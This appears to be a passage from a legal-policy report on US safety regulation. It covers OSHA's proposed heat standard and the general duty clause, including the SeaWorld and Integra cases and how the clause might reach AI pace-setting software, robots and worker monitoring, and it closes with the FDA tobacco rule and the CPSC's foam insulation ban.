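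The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission voted two to one in February 2019 to reverse the judge, finding that OSHA had proved neither a hazard nor a feasible way to reduce it (Sigel, 2019, *OSHRC Rules No General Duty Clause Hazard Or Feasible Abatement*). According to Haynes Boone, a law firm, the decision also seems to require that an employer have fair notice of a worker's health conditions. The Commission complained that the general duty clause had become a "gotcha" for employers and said OSHA should use it only as a stopgap until it could write standards.

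The decision did not exclude heat from the general duty clause. Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners* notes that the ruling depended on very specific facts. Still, the case shows how hard it is to prove afterwards, from the weather, that heat was a hazard. A high of 82°F sounds harmless, but air temperature leaves out the sun, the exertion and the man's being new, all of which his job added. His death also does not establish that the conditions were dangerous for workers in general.

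Under the proposed standard, OSHA would not have had to argue about whether that day was hazardous. At 82°F, even moderate humidity puts the heat index above 80°F, so the company would have had to limit the man's exposure or give him the 90°F protections. Its existing schedule of two 15-minute breaks and lunch might have met the requirement for a break every two hours. The main changes would have been a proper shaded break area and someone assigned to watch him for symptoms. OSHA would still have to prove that heat poses a significant risk, but only once, in the rulemaking, with evidence about thousands of workers.

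Without a standard, few heat inspections end in a citation. OSHA carried out about 7,000 between April 2022 and December 2024 and issued 60 general duty citations, according to National Law Review's *OSHA's Heat Program to Expire While Heat Standard Stalls*. It more often sent letters warning employers about hazards, 1,392 in all.

### Where heat rules stand in December 2026

The federal standard is still a proposal. OSHA held hearings in June and July 2025 and took further comments until the end of October. AIHA (2026) reports that OSHA's July 2026 agenda listed a supplemental proposal for December 2026 and final action for October 2027. Those dates are not binding, and OSHA does not appear to have published the supplemental proposal as of December 5.

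The revised version will probably be weaker. OSHA is considering making the rule less restrictive, according to KBIA's *Missouri outdoor workers face growing heat risks with federal protections in flux* (2026). A final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of what the agency proposed, and Heidingsfelder mentions a concern that labor groups might sue if OSHA departs too far from the 2024 text. A supplemental proposal should reduce that risk by letting the public comment on the new version.

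Some Republicans in Congress want no rule at all. Aggregates and Mining Today's *Bill Aimed at Ending OSHA Efforts to Finalize Proposed Heat Rule* (2026) describes a House bill that would bar OSHA from finalizing the proposal or "any substantially similar standard". Wittenberg's *Panel advances bill to kill worker heat protections* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill on party lines in July. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. Its prospects after that look poor, since Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) projects that Democrats will control both chambers.

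Meanwhile, OSHA continues to inspect for heat. Its enforcement program expired on April 8, 2026, and the agency renewed it two days later for five years. National Law Review's *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness* (2026) reports that the new version adds 22 industries but drops the numerical goal for inspections. Inspectors must also document the day's heat index, wind and humidity, and how "workplace operations and exposures" relate to the potential for illness, which is the kind of evidence OSHA lacked in *Sturgill*.

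Seven states have heat rules: California, Colorado, Maryland, Minnesota, Nevada, Oregon and Washington. Washington has also begun work on an indoor rule and plans to share a draft before holding more meetings in 2027, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Schedules Public Meetings on Possible Indoor Heat Rule for Workers* (2026). Florida and Texas have instead prohibited local heat protections.

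### Writing the job into the trigger

Under the COVID-19 rule, an employer's duties depended on its size. The heat proposal instead ties each duty to a level of exposure, as the noise rule did. If OSHA can show that a job becomes more dangerous than ordinary life at the level that triggers a duty, it will have much of the legal argument it needs to treat heat as an occupational danger rather than a general one.

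The heat index is an imperfect trigger for this purpose because it measures weather that workers share with everyone else and leaves out exertion, clothing and direct sun. The exemptions account for the job by excluding desk work, air-conditioned rooms and brief exposures, but they don't exclude light outdoor work. Anyone challenging the rule would surely cite an example like a parking attendant who sits in the shade all afternoon at 82°F. The rule would cover the attendant, though the job adds little to the heat a person on a park bench experiences.

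OSHA could close the gap by exempting light work in the shade, or by requiring employers to use the wet bulb globe temperature with NIOSH's limits. The second option would fit the legal theory better, but it would be harder for a small landscaping firm to follow. The firm can check the heat index on a phone, but using the wet bulb globe temperature generally requires a special instrument and a judgment about how hard people are working. Employers also want flexibility, but if OSHA replaced the numerical thresholds with a general duty to manage heat, it would lose its simplest way of showing where ordinary summer weather ends and an occupational hazard begins.

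This way of drafting also requires something to measure. Meters can measure heat and noise, and for software that sets the pace of warehouse work, OSHA might use lifts per hour. Where a danger has no such measure, the agency would have to define the risky tasks instead, as it did for workers who handle blood.

No court has decided whether a trigger of this kind satisfies the Supreme Court's 2022 test. *Sturgill* concerned the evidence about one roof, and the failed challenge to Oregon's heat rule concerned vagueness under a state program. Employers cannot challenge the federal standard until OSHA issues it, so a ruling is unlikely before 2028 even if the agency keeps to its schedule.

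## The general duty clause, from killer whales to workplace AI

OSHA has proposed a standard for heat, but it has none for AI at work and has not announced a plan to write one. If software or a robot endangers employees in a way that no existing rule covers, the agency must rely on the general duty clause. Mondaq's *OSHA Changes Over The Past Half-Century* notes that OSHA also uses the clause for workplace violence and for ergonomic injuries from lifting, repetition and awkward postures.

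OSHA would then have to prove the clause's four elements: employees faced a hazard, the hazard was recognized, it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and there was a feasible remedy. A case about a killer whale shows how these elements work, and the dissent in that case now shapes OSHA's policy.

### The case against SeaWorld

On February 24, 2010, Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, was lying on a platform just below the surface of a pool during a show. A killer whale called Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling over, but he pulled her into the pool and would not let go, and she drowned. OSHA cited SeaWorld for letting trainers work close to its whales without protection and proposed a $70,000 fine for a willful violation. An administrative law judge upheld the citation but found the violation serious, not willful, and reduced the fine to $7,000.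 The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected SeaWorld's challenge by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014).

SeaWorld did not contest the first and third elements, since the death had shown both the hazard and the harm. It argued that it had not recognized a hazard, because its safety program controlled the risk. Under this program, SeaWorld trained the whales with food and other rewards and taught trainers to spot "precursors", behavior suggesting that a whale might become aggressive.

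An employer can win with that argument. In 2006 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission rejected a citation against the Postal Service for letting carriers deliver mail in the dark without industry-standard reflective clothing. OSHA had not shown that cars had hit carriers wearing the reflective gear they already had, or that better gear would have helped.

OSHA's evidence against SeaWorld included the company's own incident reports, which described whales that attacked without warning or ignored the signals meant to stop them. Tilikum had already killed a trainer in Canada in 1991, and SeaWorld had special rules for him. Guests and most staff had to stay five feet behind the pool walls or three feet from his head. The court reasoned that SeaWorld would not have needed such rules if it had thought he was safe.

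Feasibility was also easy to prove. After Brancheau's death, SeaWorld kept trainers behind a barrier or at a distance from Tilikum and stopped letting them swim with any of its whales. OSHA needed only to show that the company could extend these measures and make them permanent. SeaWorld never argued that they would reduce its profits.

The ruling protected trainers but not the audience. In a footnote to his dissent, Judge Kavanaugh observed that OSHA had never claimed authority to protect spectators from foul balls or hockey pucks, because spectators are not the teams' employees.

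### Can a danger be part of the job?

SeaWorld also argued that a risk inherent in a business cannot be a recognized hazard. Its lawyer, Eugene Scalia, wrote that OSHA could not use the clause to make a company change the product it offers the public (Insurance Journal, 2014). Kavanaugh largely agreed. He thought SeaWorld sold close contact between people and whales, much as the National Football League (NFL) sells a game with tackling, and that Congress had not given the Labor Department the power to change either.

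He relied on a 1986 Review Commission decision about Pelron, a chemical company that had suffered an explosion. The administrative law judge had defined the hazard as the possibility that unreacted ethylene oxide would accumulate. The Commission rejected the citation because a company that uses the chemical can never remove that possibility, and it remarked that some industrial activities are dangerous by nature. Kavanaugh read the decision as exempting an industry's normal activities from the clause. Judge Rogers, writing for the majority, read it as requiring OSHA to identify a danger that the employer can prevent. Her reading is more convincing, because OSHA had not identified anything Pelron should have done differently, whereas SeaWorld could put up a barrier.

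Kavanaugh had a better point about consistency. The Labor Department said it would not ban tackling in football or speeding in stock car racing because these were "intrinsic" to the sports, but it never explained why close contact was not intrinsic to SeaWorld's show. The majority declined to answer because SeaWorld had not raised the comparison before the Commission. A reasonable answer is that football without tackling is a different game, while SeaWorld had put on shows for three years without anyone swimming with the whales and told the court that the appearance of danger was not essential to its business.

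Even on Kavanaugh's view, most industries could not use this defense. He accepted that OSHA can make logging and construction safer, because timber and buildings are separate from the work that produces them. But in a sport or a show, he wrote, "the product is the production". A retailer that promises next-day delivery sells goods, so it could not plausibly claim that a dangerous pace in its warehouse is the product.

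A court today might be less willing to follow the majority. Rogers deferred to the Labor Department's reasonable reading of the Act, which courts can no longer do after *Loper Bright*. But courts still give OSHA and the Commission considerable deference on questions of fact, such as whether an employer recognized a particular hazard.

### OSHA proposes to adopt the dissent

In July 2025, OSHA said that it now "preliminarily concurs" with Kavanaugh's concerns. Its proposed rule, OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), would excuse employers from removing a hazard that arises from an inherently risky activity if three conditions hold:

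- the activity is integral to the essential function of a "professional or performance-based occupation";
- the employer cannot eliminate the hazard without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity;
- the employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard without altering the nature of the activity.

The proposal lists live entertainment, animal handling, professional sports, motorsports, combat training and dangerous journalism as examples but does not limit the exemption to them. OSHA estimated that the exemption would cover the work of about 1,500 employees and save their employers roughly $514,000 a year, but it did not estimate the injuries that might result.

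OSHA justified the change partly by the major questions doctrine, citing the Supreme Court's decision on the agency's COVID-19 rule. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the change's savings of half a million dollars a year. OSHA said only that the doctrine could apply if the agency used the clause broadly against whole sectors such as professional sports, but it gave no sign that anyone planned to do so.

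Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, objects in The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* that OSHA could instead decline to bring cases it thinks unwise. She suspects the rule is meant to restrict future administrations, and fears that its open-ended list would let other industries claim the exemption. The law firm Jenner & Block similarly finds in *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape* that OSHA's reasoning extends to any job with inherent risks. Emergency response is an obvious candidate for exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* (2025).

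The exemption would apply to particular hazards, and its third condition would still require reasonable precautions, so McFerran overstates its effect when she writes that employers in the exempt occupations would have no general duty to provide a safe workplace. Malpartida (2026) reports in *Report From Day 1 Of The 2026 ABA OSH Law Conference* that lawyers on a conference panel were less critical of the proposal. They thought it would clarify the clause and stop OSHA from citing hazards that an employer cannot remove without destroying the activity's purpose.

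The rule might not have helped SeaWorld. The company would have had to show that barriers fundamentally altered its shows, and the majority in 2014 found that they did not. OSHA left the key terms undefined, so the judges' disagreement about what is essential to a whale show would continue under the new rule.

Jordan Barab, a former OSHA deputy, argues that the agency has no authority to narrow a duty that Congress wrote. Since *Loper Bright*, courts owe no more deference to a narrow reading than to a broad one. But the proposal could work even if OSHA's reading is wrong, because employees cannot sue under the clause, and a court will probably never consider the question unless OSHA issues a citation. State agencies that run their own safety programs would not have to adopt the exemption.

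The proposal appears to be still pending in December 2026. The comment period ended on November 1, 2025, according to OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking*. The law firm Orr & Reno reports that the government's July 2026 regulatory agenda listed public hearings on the proposal for August, but OSHA's published hearing schedule for that month had no session on the clause. The White House normally reviews a final rule before it is issued, and the government's public list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, showed no OSHA rule awaiting review in late October.

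### When the danger is a stranger

SeaWorld owned its whales and decided who went near them. Employers have much less control over violent strangers, and in 2022 the Supreme Court cited crime as an example of a universal risk. That decision depended on the word "occupational", which the general duty clause does not contain, but OSHA faces a similar problem under the clause because it has to show that the employer could have prevented the harm.

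In 1995 an administrative law judge rejected a citation against Megawest, a company that managed apartment buildings where residents had threatened or attacked staff. The D.C. Circuit later said the citation failed because Megawest could not prevent potentially criminal acts by residents.

*Ramsey Winch v. Henry* (2009) concerned an Oklahoma law that required employers to let employees keep guns in locked cars in company parking lots. Several companies sued, and a trial judge agreed that the law conflicted with the general duty clause because guns on company property increased the risk of workplace violence. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit reversed. OSHA had never told employers to ban guns from parking lots and had declined a request to write a standard on firearms at work, so the court saw no recognized hazard that the law would prevent employers from removing. The decision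 suggests that a general fear of violence is not enough to support a citation, but it does not rule out citing an employer over guns, because the case was about a conflict between state and federal law.

The Review Commission reached a different result in 2019 in a case against Integra Health Management. The company sent employees to visit people with mental illness and other chronic conditions and help them get medical care. In December 2012, a client with a history of violent crime stabbed an employee to death at his home. After an earlier visit, she had written that she was uncomfortable being alone indoors with him. The Commission upheld OSHA's citation because the danger came from the job itself, which required employees to meet clients with violent histories, often alone. Integra could not control the client, but it could have looked into his background, sent two people or given staff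 a better way to report concerns and get help.

*Integra* fits the Supreme Court's distinction between universal and occupational risks quite well. Anyone might meet a violent stranger, but few people have to visit one for their job. The ruling also helps with AI, because a hospital or warehouse usually cannot change the model it buys from a developer, but it can decide which tasks to give the model and how close people must work to the machines the model controls.

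### Pace, robots and monitoring

No court appears to have applied the general duty clause to an AI system. The first element should usually be the easiest to prove, because the equipment or task that endangers the employee is in the workplace. How hard the other three are to prove depends on how the employer uses AI.

| Use of AI | Recognized? | Serious physical harm? | Feasible fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
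| Software that sets the pace of work | Probably, for lifting and repetitive strain | Yes, if the injuries are disabling | Hardest to prove, because OSHA must show what change of pace or method would reduce injuries |
| Robots beside people | Yes for collisions and crushing, less clearly for a new kind of failure | Yes | Usually, through barriers, distance or lower speeds |
| Constant monitoring | Increasingly, as a source of stress | Hardest to prove, because stress alone is not physical harm | Probably, by monitoring less |

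In a growing number of workplaces, software decides which tasks employees do, in what order and how quickly. In *Department of Labor*, a 2024 chapter on how the department could regulate AI, Shaw warns that this software can impose an unsustainable pace that causes accidents and strains muscles and joints.

An employer might argue that a quota is a policy, not a hazard. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in a 1984 case about American Cyanamid, which had barred women of childbearing age from jobs with high lead exposure unless they had been sterilized. The court held that the clause covers physical conditions, not policies. But it later explained in *SeaWorld* that the sterilization policy did not affect employees while they were working. A quota does affect employees while they work, because it determines how many boxes they lift in an hour.

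Recognition should not be a serious obstacle either. In a 1997 case about a Pepperidge Farm bakery, the Review Commission accepted that lifting and repetitive motion can be recognized hazards. OSHA still lost the part of the case about repetitive motion because it had not proved that the company could feasibly do more than it already had. Proving feasibility is probably the main difficulty with pace-setting software as well. If OSHA wants a warehouse to reduce its quota from 300 items an hour to 250, it needs evidence that the lower quota would materially reduce injuries and that the business could operate with it.

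OSHA's best-known attempt to deal with warehouse injuries ended in a settlement with Amazon in December 2024. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and adopt ergonomic measures, including risk assessments, adjustable workstations and job rotation, across its US warehouses under federal jurisdiction. OSHA closed its ergonomics cases at ten of them. A series of individual citations can therefore change practice across a large company, but the settlement did not establish a legal precedent or a safe limit on the pace of work. OSHA cannot easily set such a limit by rule, because Congress repealed its ergonomics standard in 2001 and barred it from issuing a substantially similar one without new legislation.

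**Robots.** A robot arm or a self-driving cart can crush someone, so serious physical harm is easy to show. OSHA may not need the general duty clause, since its existing standards on machine guards and on cutting power during repairs cover many of these accidents. The July 2026 agenda included a planned proposal to update the rule on cutting power. The clause matters most for robots that move around people without a fence, because OSHA has no specific standard for that use.

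*SeaWorld* is a close precedent for AI-controlled robots. SeaWorld had trained its whales to behave safely and offered statistics to show that they were predictable, but the administrative law judge found the statistics not rigorous enough. An employer might similarly rely on a robot's training and test record. If the employer's own reports showed that the robot sometimes moved unexpectedly, it would be enough for OSHA to prove that the employer knew close contact was dangerous, even if no one had predicted the exact movement that killed a worker.

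A failure that nobody in the industry has seen before is harder for OSHA to cite. Suppose a software update causes two carts that have always avoided people to mistake a kneeling worker for empty floor. OSHA could not define the hazard as the possibility of an AI mistake, because *Pelron* rules out hazards that an employer can never remove. If OSHA defined the hazard as this precise error, the employer could truthfully say it had never heard of such an error. OSHA would do better to cite the practice of letting carts travel at full speed near people, which the industry probably recognizes as dangerous and can prevent.

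The software's developer may know about a failure long before its customers do. That knowledge counts against an employer only if it has reached the employer or become common in the employer's industry. There is no such delay at an AI laboratory that uses its own software, because the developer is also the employer. Elsewhere the delay could last for months, and a new version of the software may be out by then.

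Employers use AI to monitor workers by analyzing video, keystrokes, location and tone of voice. *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, given to a House subcommittee, states that nearly three-quarters of US employers report using tracking tools and that 59% monitor employees' screens in real time. Those figures come from a survey published by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, so they may be somewhat high. Steffens, who works for a nonprofit that advocates for workers, links AI management tools to stress, burnout and injury.

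Stress and burnout alone do not satisfy the clause, which requires "death or serious physical harm". That wording leaves much less room for argument than the word "illnesses", which the Fifth Circuit had to interpret when it excluded mental illness from OSHA's record-keeping rules in July 2026. OSHA could still act where monitoring leads to a physical injury, for instance if drivers skip rest or warehouse staff lift unsafely because a system penalizes every pause. But the case would then be about fatigue or lifting, and OSHA would have to prove that the monitoring contributed to it. Linking years of stress to one employee's heart attack would be even harder.

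Loss of privacy is not physical harm either, and the general duty clause covers only harm to employees. Nurses report that hospitals give them too little time with patients because AI "acuity scores" underestimate how sick the patients are. If a patient dies as a result, the hospital may be liable under other laws, but it has not violated the clause. OSHA would need evidence that the staffing also endangered the nurses, for example by making them lift patients without help.

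### Standards or employers' own programs

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the legal group Governing for Impact published Shaw's chapter when the Biden administration was looking for ways to regulate AI under existing laws. The chapter suggested that the Labor Department use rules, guidance and enforcement to protect employees' health from automated management. The groups offered these ideas as a starting point for discussion and said each needed more vetting. Some of the more detailed proposals relied on wage law. One, for example, would require employers to keep understandable records of how software sets pay. An advantage of using wage law is that the department would not have to prove an injury.

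Shaw also suggested treating electronic supervision as evidence that a company controls its workers. This could matter for safety law too, because control largely determines whether a freelancer counts as an employee. A delivery company that directs every turn its drivers make would find it harder to deny that it employs them.

The politics have since changed. Orr & Reno's summary of the July 2026 agenda lists about 30 OSHA items, none on AI. A presidential order also directs agencies to identify ten existing rules or guidance documents to repeal for each new one they issue. US federal law has no counterpart to the duties on digital work systems now in Australian law.

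At a House subcommittee hearing on May 13, 2026, Republicans argued for a flexible approach led by industry. The subcommittee's chairman, Ryan Mackenzie, said that many companies already have safety programs that go beyond what regulations require (Bloomberg Law, *AI Adds New Element to the Work-Safety Debate on Capitol Hill*, 2026). He pointed to companies that use monitoring systems to prevent vehicle accidents, a leading cause of death at work.

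Employers have a reasonable case here. A camera that makes a driver feel watched may also detect that she is falling asleep. OSHA took years just to propose a heat standard, and a detailed rule on warehouse robots could be obsolete before it took effect. A company that studies its own near misses can adjust a robot's speed the same day.

The argument is strongest where accidents are sudden and expensive for the employer, as vehicle crashes usually are. It is weaker for the pace of work, because the employer benefits immediately from faster work, while a back injury may take years to develop, and the worker may have left by then. Steffens adds that employees often cannot see or challenge how the software makes its decisions. She wants employers to disclose what monitoring software they use and why, and workers to have a say through their unions.

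The general duty clause already lets employers choose their own methods as long as they deal with recognized dangers, so flexible programs do not have to replace it. But OSHA has fewer people to check whether employers are dealing with those dangers. Haynes Boone reports that the number of federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in January 2026. Michael Felsen, a retired Labor Department lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that cases under the clause also take more work than cases under a specific standard.

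Under the clause, OSHA can also use a company's good records against it. SeaWorld's incident reports helped prove that it had recognized the danger, and its new precautions helped prove that a remedy was feasible. An AI system that logs every near miss in a warehouse would give OSHA the same kind of evidence. An employer cannot safely avoid this by keeping no records, because OSHA can also rely on what the rest of the industry knows. If warehouse companies agreed on a safe picking rate, OSHA could use the agreement as evidence against any company that exceeded the rate. That would make industry-led standards much more useful to workers, but it also gives employers a reason to keep them vague.

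## Tobacco and foam insulation: widespread risks under product safety law

OSHA can cite a warehouse for letting a robot injure its workers, but it cannot protect a customer who buys the same robot for a garage. Product safety law regulates the product itself, so in principle it applies no matter how many people face the danger or where they face it. Agencies tried to use it against two widespread risks, tobacco and foam insulation. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. The insulation, which the CPSC banned in 1982, released a gas that might have caused up to 51 cancers among every million people who lived with it for nine years. Courts threw out both rules, but neither court objected that too many people faced the danger.

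### The first attempts to regulate tobacco

Cigarettes would ordinarily be consumer products under the CPSA because people buy them for personal use, but the definition in the U.S. Code expressly excludes "tobacco and tobacco products". That exclusion did not extend to the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, an older law on dangerous household substances that the CPSC also enforces and that did not then mention tobacco.

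In 1974 the American Public Health Association and Senator Frank Moss asked the CPSC to use the older law against cigarettes that yielded more than 21 milligrams of tar. As Justice O'Connor recounted in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the CPSC decided it had no such authority, a federal trial court disagreed and ordered it to reconsider, and in 1976 Congress ended the dispute by excluding tobacco from that law as well.

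The OSH Act has no tobacco exclusion. In May 1987 three public interest groups petitioned OSHA for an emergency temporary standard against smoking in most indoor workplaces. OSHA refused in 1989 because the data on exposure did not show a grave danger. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1991, accepting that OSHA could not quantify the workplace risk well enough.

A permanent standard requires only a significant risk, and the evidence of risk soon grew stronger. In December 1992 the EPA concluded that secondhand smoke increases the risk of cancer. OSHA's *Indoor Air Quality* (1994) then proposed a permanent standard whose smoking provisions would have applied to every workplace under the agency's jurisdiction. Employers would have had to ban smoking or confine it to separate, enclosed rooms vented directly outdoors. In offices and other nonindustrial buildings, they would also have had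 to maintain ventilation systems and control contaminants such as mold and pesticides.

OSHA withdrew the proposed rule in December 2001. In *Indoor Air Quality* (2001), it explained that many states, local governments and employers had already restricted smoking. The agency also had little evidence to support the ventilation provisions and wanted to spend its resources on other projects.

Some evidence supported the first reason. The president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids said that the number of states where 60% or more of indoor employees had a smoke-free workplace rose from two in 1993 to 47 in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OSHA Drops Plan for Smoke-Free Workplace*. EHS Today's *OSHA Snuffs Out Indoor Air Proposal With Support Of Anti-Smoking Groups* (2001) reports that his group and other major health organizations supported the withdrawal. They may also have feared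 a weak federal rule, since an OSHA standard can displace state workplace rules on the same issue.

As a result, no court decided whether tobacco smoke was an occupational hazard. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 test, OSHA would have to show that a job exposes people to more smoke than they breathe elsewhere. OSHA could probably have shown this in the 1980s for a nonsmoker who sat among smokers all day and went home to a smoke-free house, but not for one who lived with a heavy smoker. Employers can also keep smoke out of a building much more easily than a virus. But a smoking rule for every workplace could have been criticized as too broad, as the COVID-19 rule was.

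### Cigarettes as drug-delivery devices

While OSHA's proposal was pending, the FDA turned to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act defines a drug to include any article other than food that is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and it defines a device similarly. In August 1996 the FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug, because it alters mood and causes addiction, and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It found that manufacturers intended these effects, since anyone in the business could foresee them, people smoked mainly to obtain them, and the companies' own research showed that they had designed cigarettes to supply active doses of nicotine.

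The FDA tried to keep children from smoking rather than ban cigarettes, because it had found that 82% of adult smokers first smoked before they were 18. Its rules prohibited free samples, most vending-machine sales, and all sales to anyone under 18, and they required shops to check the identification of buyers under 27. They also restricted most print advertising to black-and-white text and barred tobacco brands from sponsoring sports and concerts.

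Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. O'Connor was willing to assume that cigarettes could meet the definitions without any health claims by the seller, but she concluded that they did not fit the rest of the statute:

1. The Act lets the FDA keep a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use.
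2. The FDA had itself found that tobacco was unsafe, and no directions for use could make it safe.
3. If the Act covered tobacco, the FDA would therefore have to ban it.
4. Since 1965 Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health, all of which assumed that sales would continue.
5. Congress therefore could not have meant the FDA to have authority over tobacco.

The FDA disputed the third step, arguing that a ban would be more dangerous than regulation because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal and a black market might sell them worse cigarettes. O'Connor replied that the Act requires the FDA to consider whether a product is safe for the person using it, not whether one government policy would cause fewer deaths than another.

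She also relied on the agency's history. The FDA and its predecessor had said since 1914 that they could not regulate tobacco unless the seller made health claims, and Congress had legislated on that understanding. She also doubted that Congress would delegate a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion". Later major questions decisions built on that passage. The FDA lost even though courts then deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations.

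Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought cigarettes plainly met the definitions and that regulating them served the Act's purpose of protecting health. He illustrated his objection to the third step with a hypothetical in which unregulated smoking kills four people in every thousand, regulated smoking kills one, and a ban kills two because of the black market. On the majority's reading, the FDA would have to choose between the ban and doing nothing, although regulation would save the most lives. Breyer also pointed out that the Act's section on bans says the FDA "may" ban a dangerous device.

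Breyer also noted that Congress had rejected bills to deny the FDA authority over tobacco as well as bills to grant it, and that a 1997 law expressly left the question open. The 1976 exclusion suggests that Congress wanted to keep agencies away from cigarettes, but it also shows that Congress knew how to exclude tobacco from an agency's authority and never did so for the FDA. Breyer probably had the better reading of the 1938 text, while O'Connor's strongest evidence came from later laws.

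Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. The new law also solved the problem of the forced ban by letting the FDA set tobacco standards that are appropriate for protecting public health, without finding that cigarettes are safe. Only Congress can ban cigarettes altogether.

The tobacco cases suggest that narrow AI laws could make it harder to apply older safety statutes to AI. If Congress passed several such laws, for example on disclosure, and assumed in each that no agency had wider powers, a company could argue that the older statutes did not cover AI. Failed AI bills would be much weaker evidence for that argument, because O'Connor did not rely on rejected bills alone.

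### The foam insulation ban

Urea-formaldehyde foam was a cheap way to insulate existing houses. Installers mixed a resin with a foaming agent and compressed gas, then pumped the foam into the walls, where it hardened. It resisted fire and saved energy, but it released formaldehyde, mostly in the first few months. Formaldehyde is present in outdoor air, plywood, shampoo and every cell of the human body, so the CPSC was dealing with added exposure to something everyone already encountered.

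A consumer protection office in Denver asked the CPSC to act in 1976. In 1982 the agency voted 4–1 to ban the foam in homes and schools, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *CPSC Bans Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation (UFFI)* (1982) announced, because of the risks of irritation and cancer. The ban did not apply to foam already in people's walls. The formaldehyde industry challenged it, and in April 1983 the Fifth Circuit struck it down. Chief Judge Clark, in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), described how the CPSC had estimated the cancer risk:

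1. It collected measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam and calculated that formaldehyde averaged 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation. The average in 103 homes without the foam was 0.03 ppm.
2. It took its evidence that formaldehyde causes cancer from an experiment by the Chemical Industry Institute for Toxicology, in which 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 ppm for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer.
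3. It used a computer model called Global 79 to extrapolate from the rats to people at much lower doses, on the assumption that no dose is free of risk.

For a person who spent 16 hours a day in a foam-insulated home for nine years, the model's estimate of the additional cancer risk ranged from zero to 51 in a million. The upper figure is about one in 20,000, or a twentieth of the level OSHA generally treats as clearly significant, although OSHA's level assumes 45 years of exposure. The court objected to the data and did not say that the risk was too small to regulate.

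The home measurements were the weakest part. Of the 1,164 homes, 827 belonged to people who had complained about the foam, and some of those homes had unusually high levels because of faulty installation. A Canadian study found an average of 0.054 ppm in foam-insulated homes that had been the subject of inquiries, 0.04 ppm in randomly selected homes with the foam, and 0.034 ppm in homes without it. This suggests that the foam added only 0.006 ppm to a typical home, about an eighth of the difference between the CPSC's two averages. The study did not account for the foam's age, so its result is not decisive either. But the CPSC never explained why it had not tested a random sample before imposing a ban.

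Laboratory tests of nine wall panels gave the CPSC a similar estimate of up to 37 cancers in a million. The laboratory had kept the panels under black plastic in an open carport for at least nine months. The court thought the panels resembled a house with no heating or air conditioning.

The court's criticism of the rat study is less convincing. Clark wrote that 20 more or 20 fewer cancers would have drastically changed the prediction, and that scientists should not make precise estimates from one experiment with 240 subjects. But 240 animals is a large number for one dose in this kind of experiment, and 20 fewer cancers would have lowered the rate only from 43% to 35%. The CPSC had also given a range, not a precise estimate. A better objection is that the rats breathed about 180 times the concentration in an average foam-insulated home. The court mentioned only in a footnote that the same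 study found no statistically significant number of cancers at 5.6 or 2 ppm.

The industry's evidence was eleven studies of about 10,000 workers exposed to formaldehyde, none of which found a significant excess of cancer. The court agreed with the CPSC that studies of so few workers were very unlikely to detect a risk of one in 20,000. It therefore found only that the CPSC had not shown how dangerous the foam was, not that the foam was safe. In 2004, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, whose former director the court had quoted against the CPSC's method, classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen. That supports the CPSC's concern that formaldehyde causes cancer, but does not confirm its estimate of the risk in houses.

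The evidence on irritation had a similar gap. The CPSC had investigated 350 homes where people reported symptoms such as coughs, headaches and sore eyes, and the court accepted that the complaints identified "a real problem". But the CPSC had no estimate of how common such reactions would be at the levels people usually breathed. Its only evidence was an estimate that somewhat less than 20% of people might respond at 0.25 ppm, about three times the average in foam-insulated homes.

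The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, the Solicitor General wrote that his decision did not reflect any disagreement with the merits of the ban.

### What the CPSC must prove

A more recent case involved a much simpler danger, window-blind cords that can strangle small children. The Consumer Product Safety Commission counted at least 209 deaths and near-deaths from them between 2009 and 2021. Its *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) in effect prohibited accessible cords longer than eight inches on made-to-order blinds. The manufacturers' trade association sued, and the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule in an opinion by Judge Pan, *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023).

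To defend a rule under *Gulf South*, the CPSC must estimate how likely the injury is, at least in general terms and at the exposures people actually experience, before it weighs the product's danger against the burden of reducing it. The likelihood does not have to meet a fixed minimum like OSHA's one in a thousand.

How much evidence this takes depends on how obvious the danger is. The CPSC did not need a computer model to show that removing a cord prevents a child from strangling on it, and Pan accepted this as common sense.

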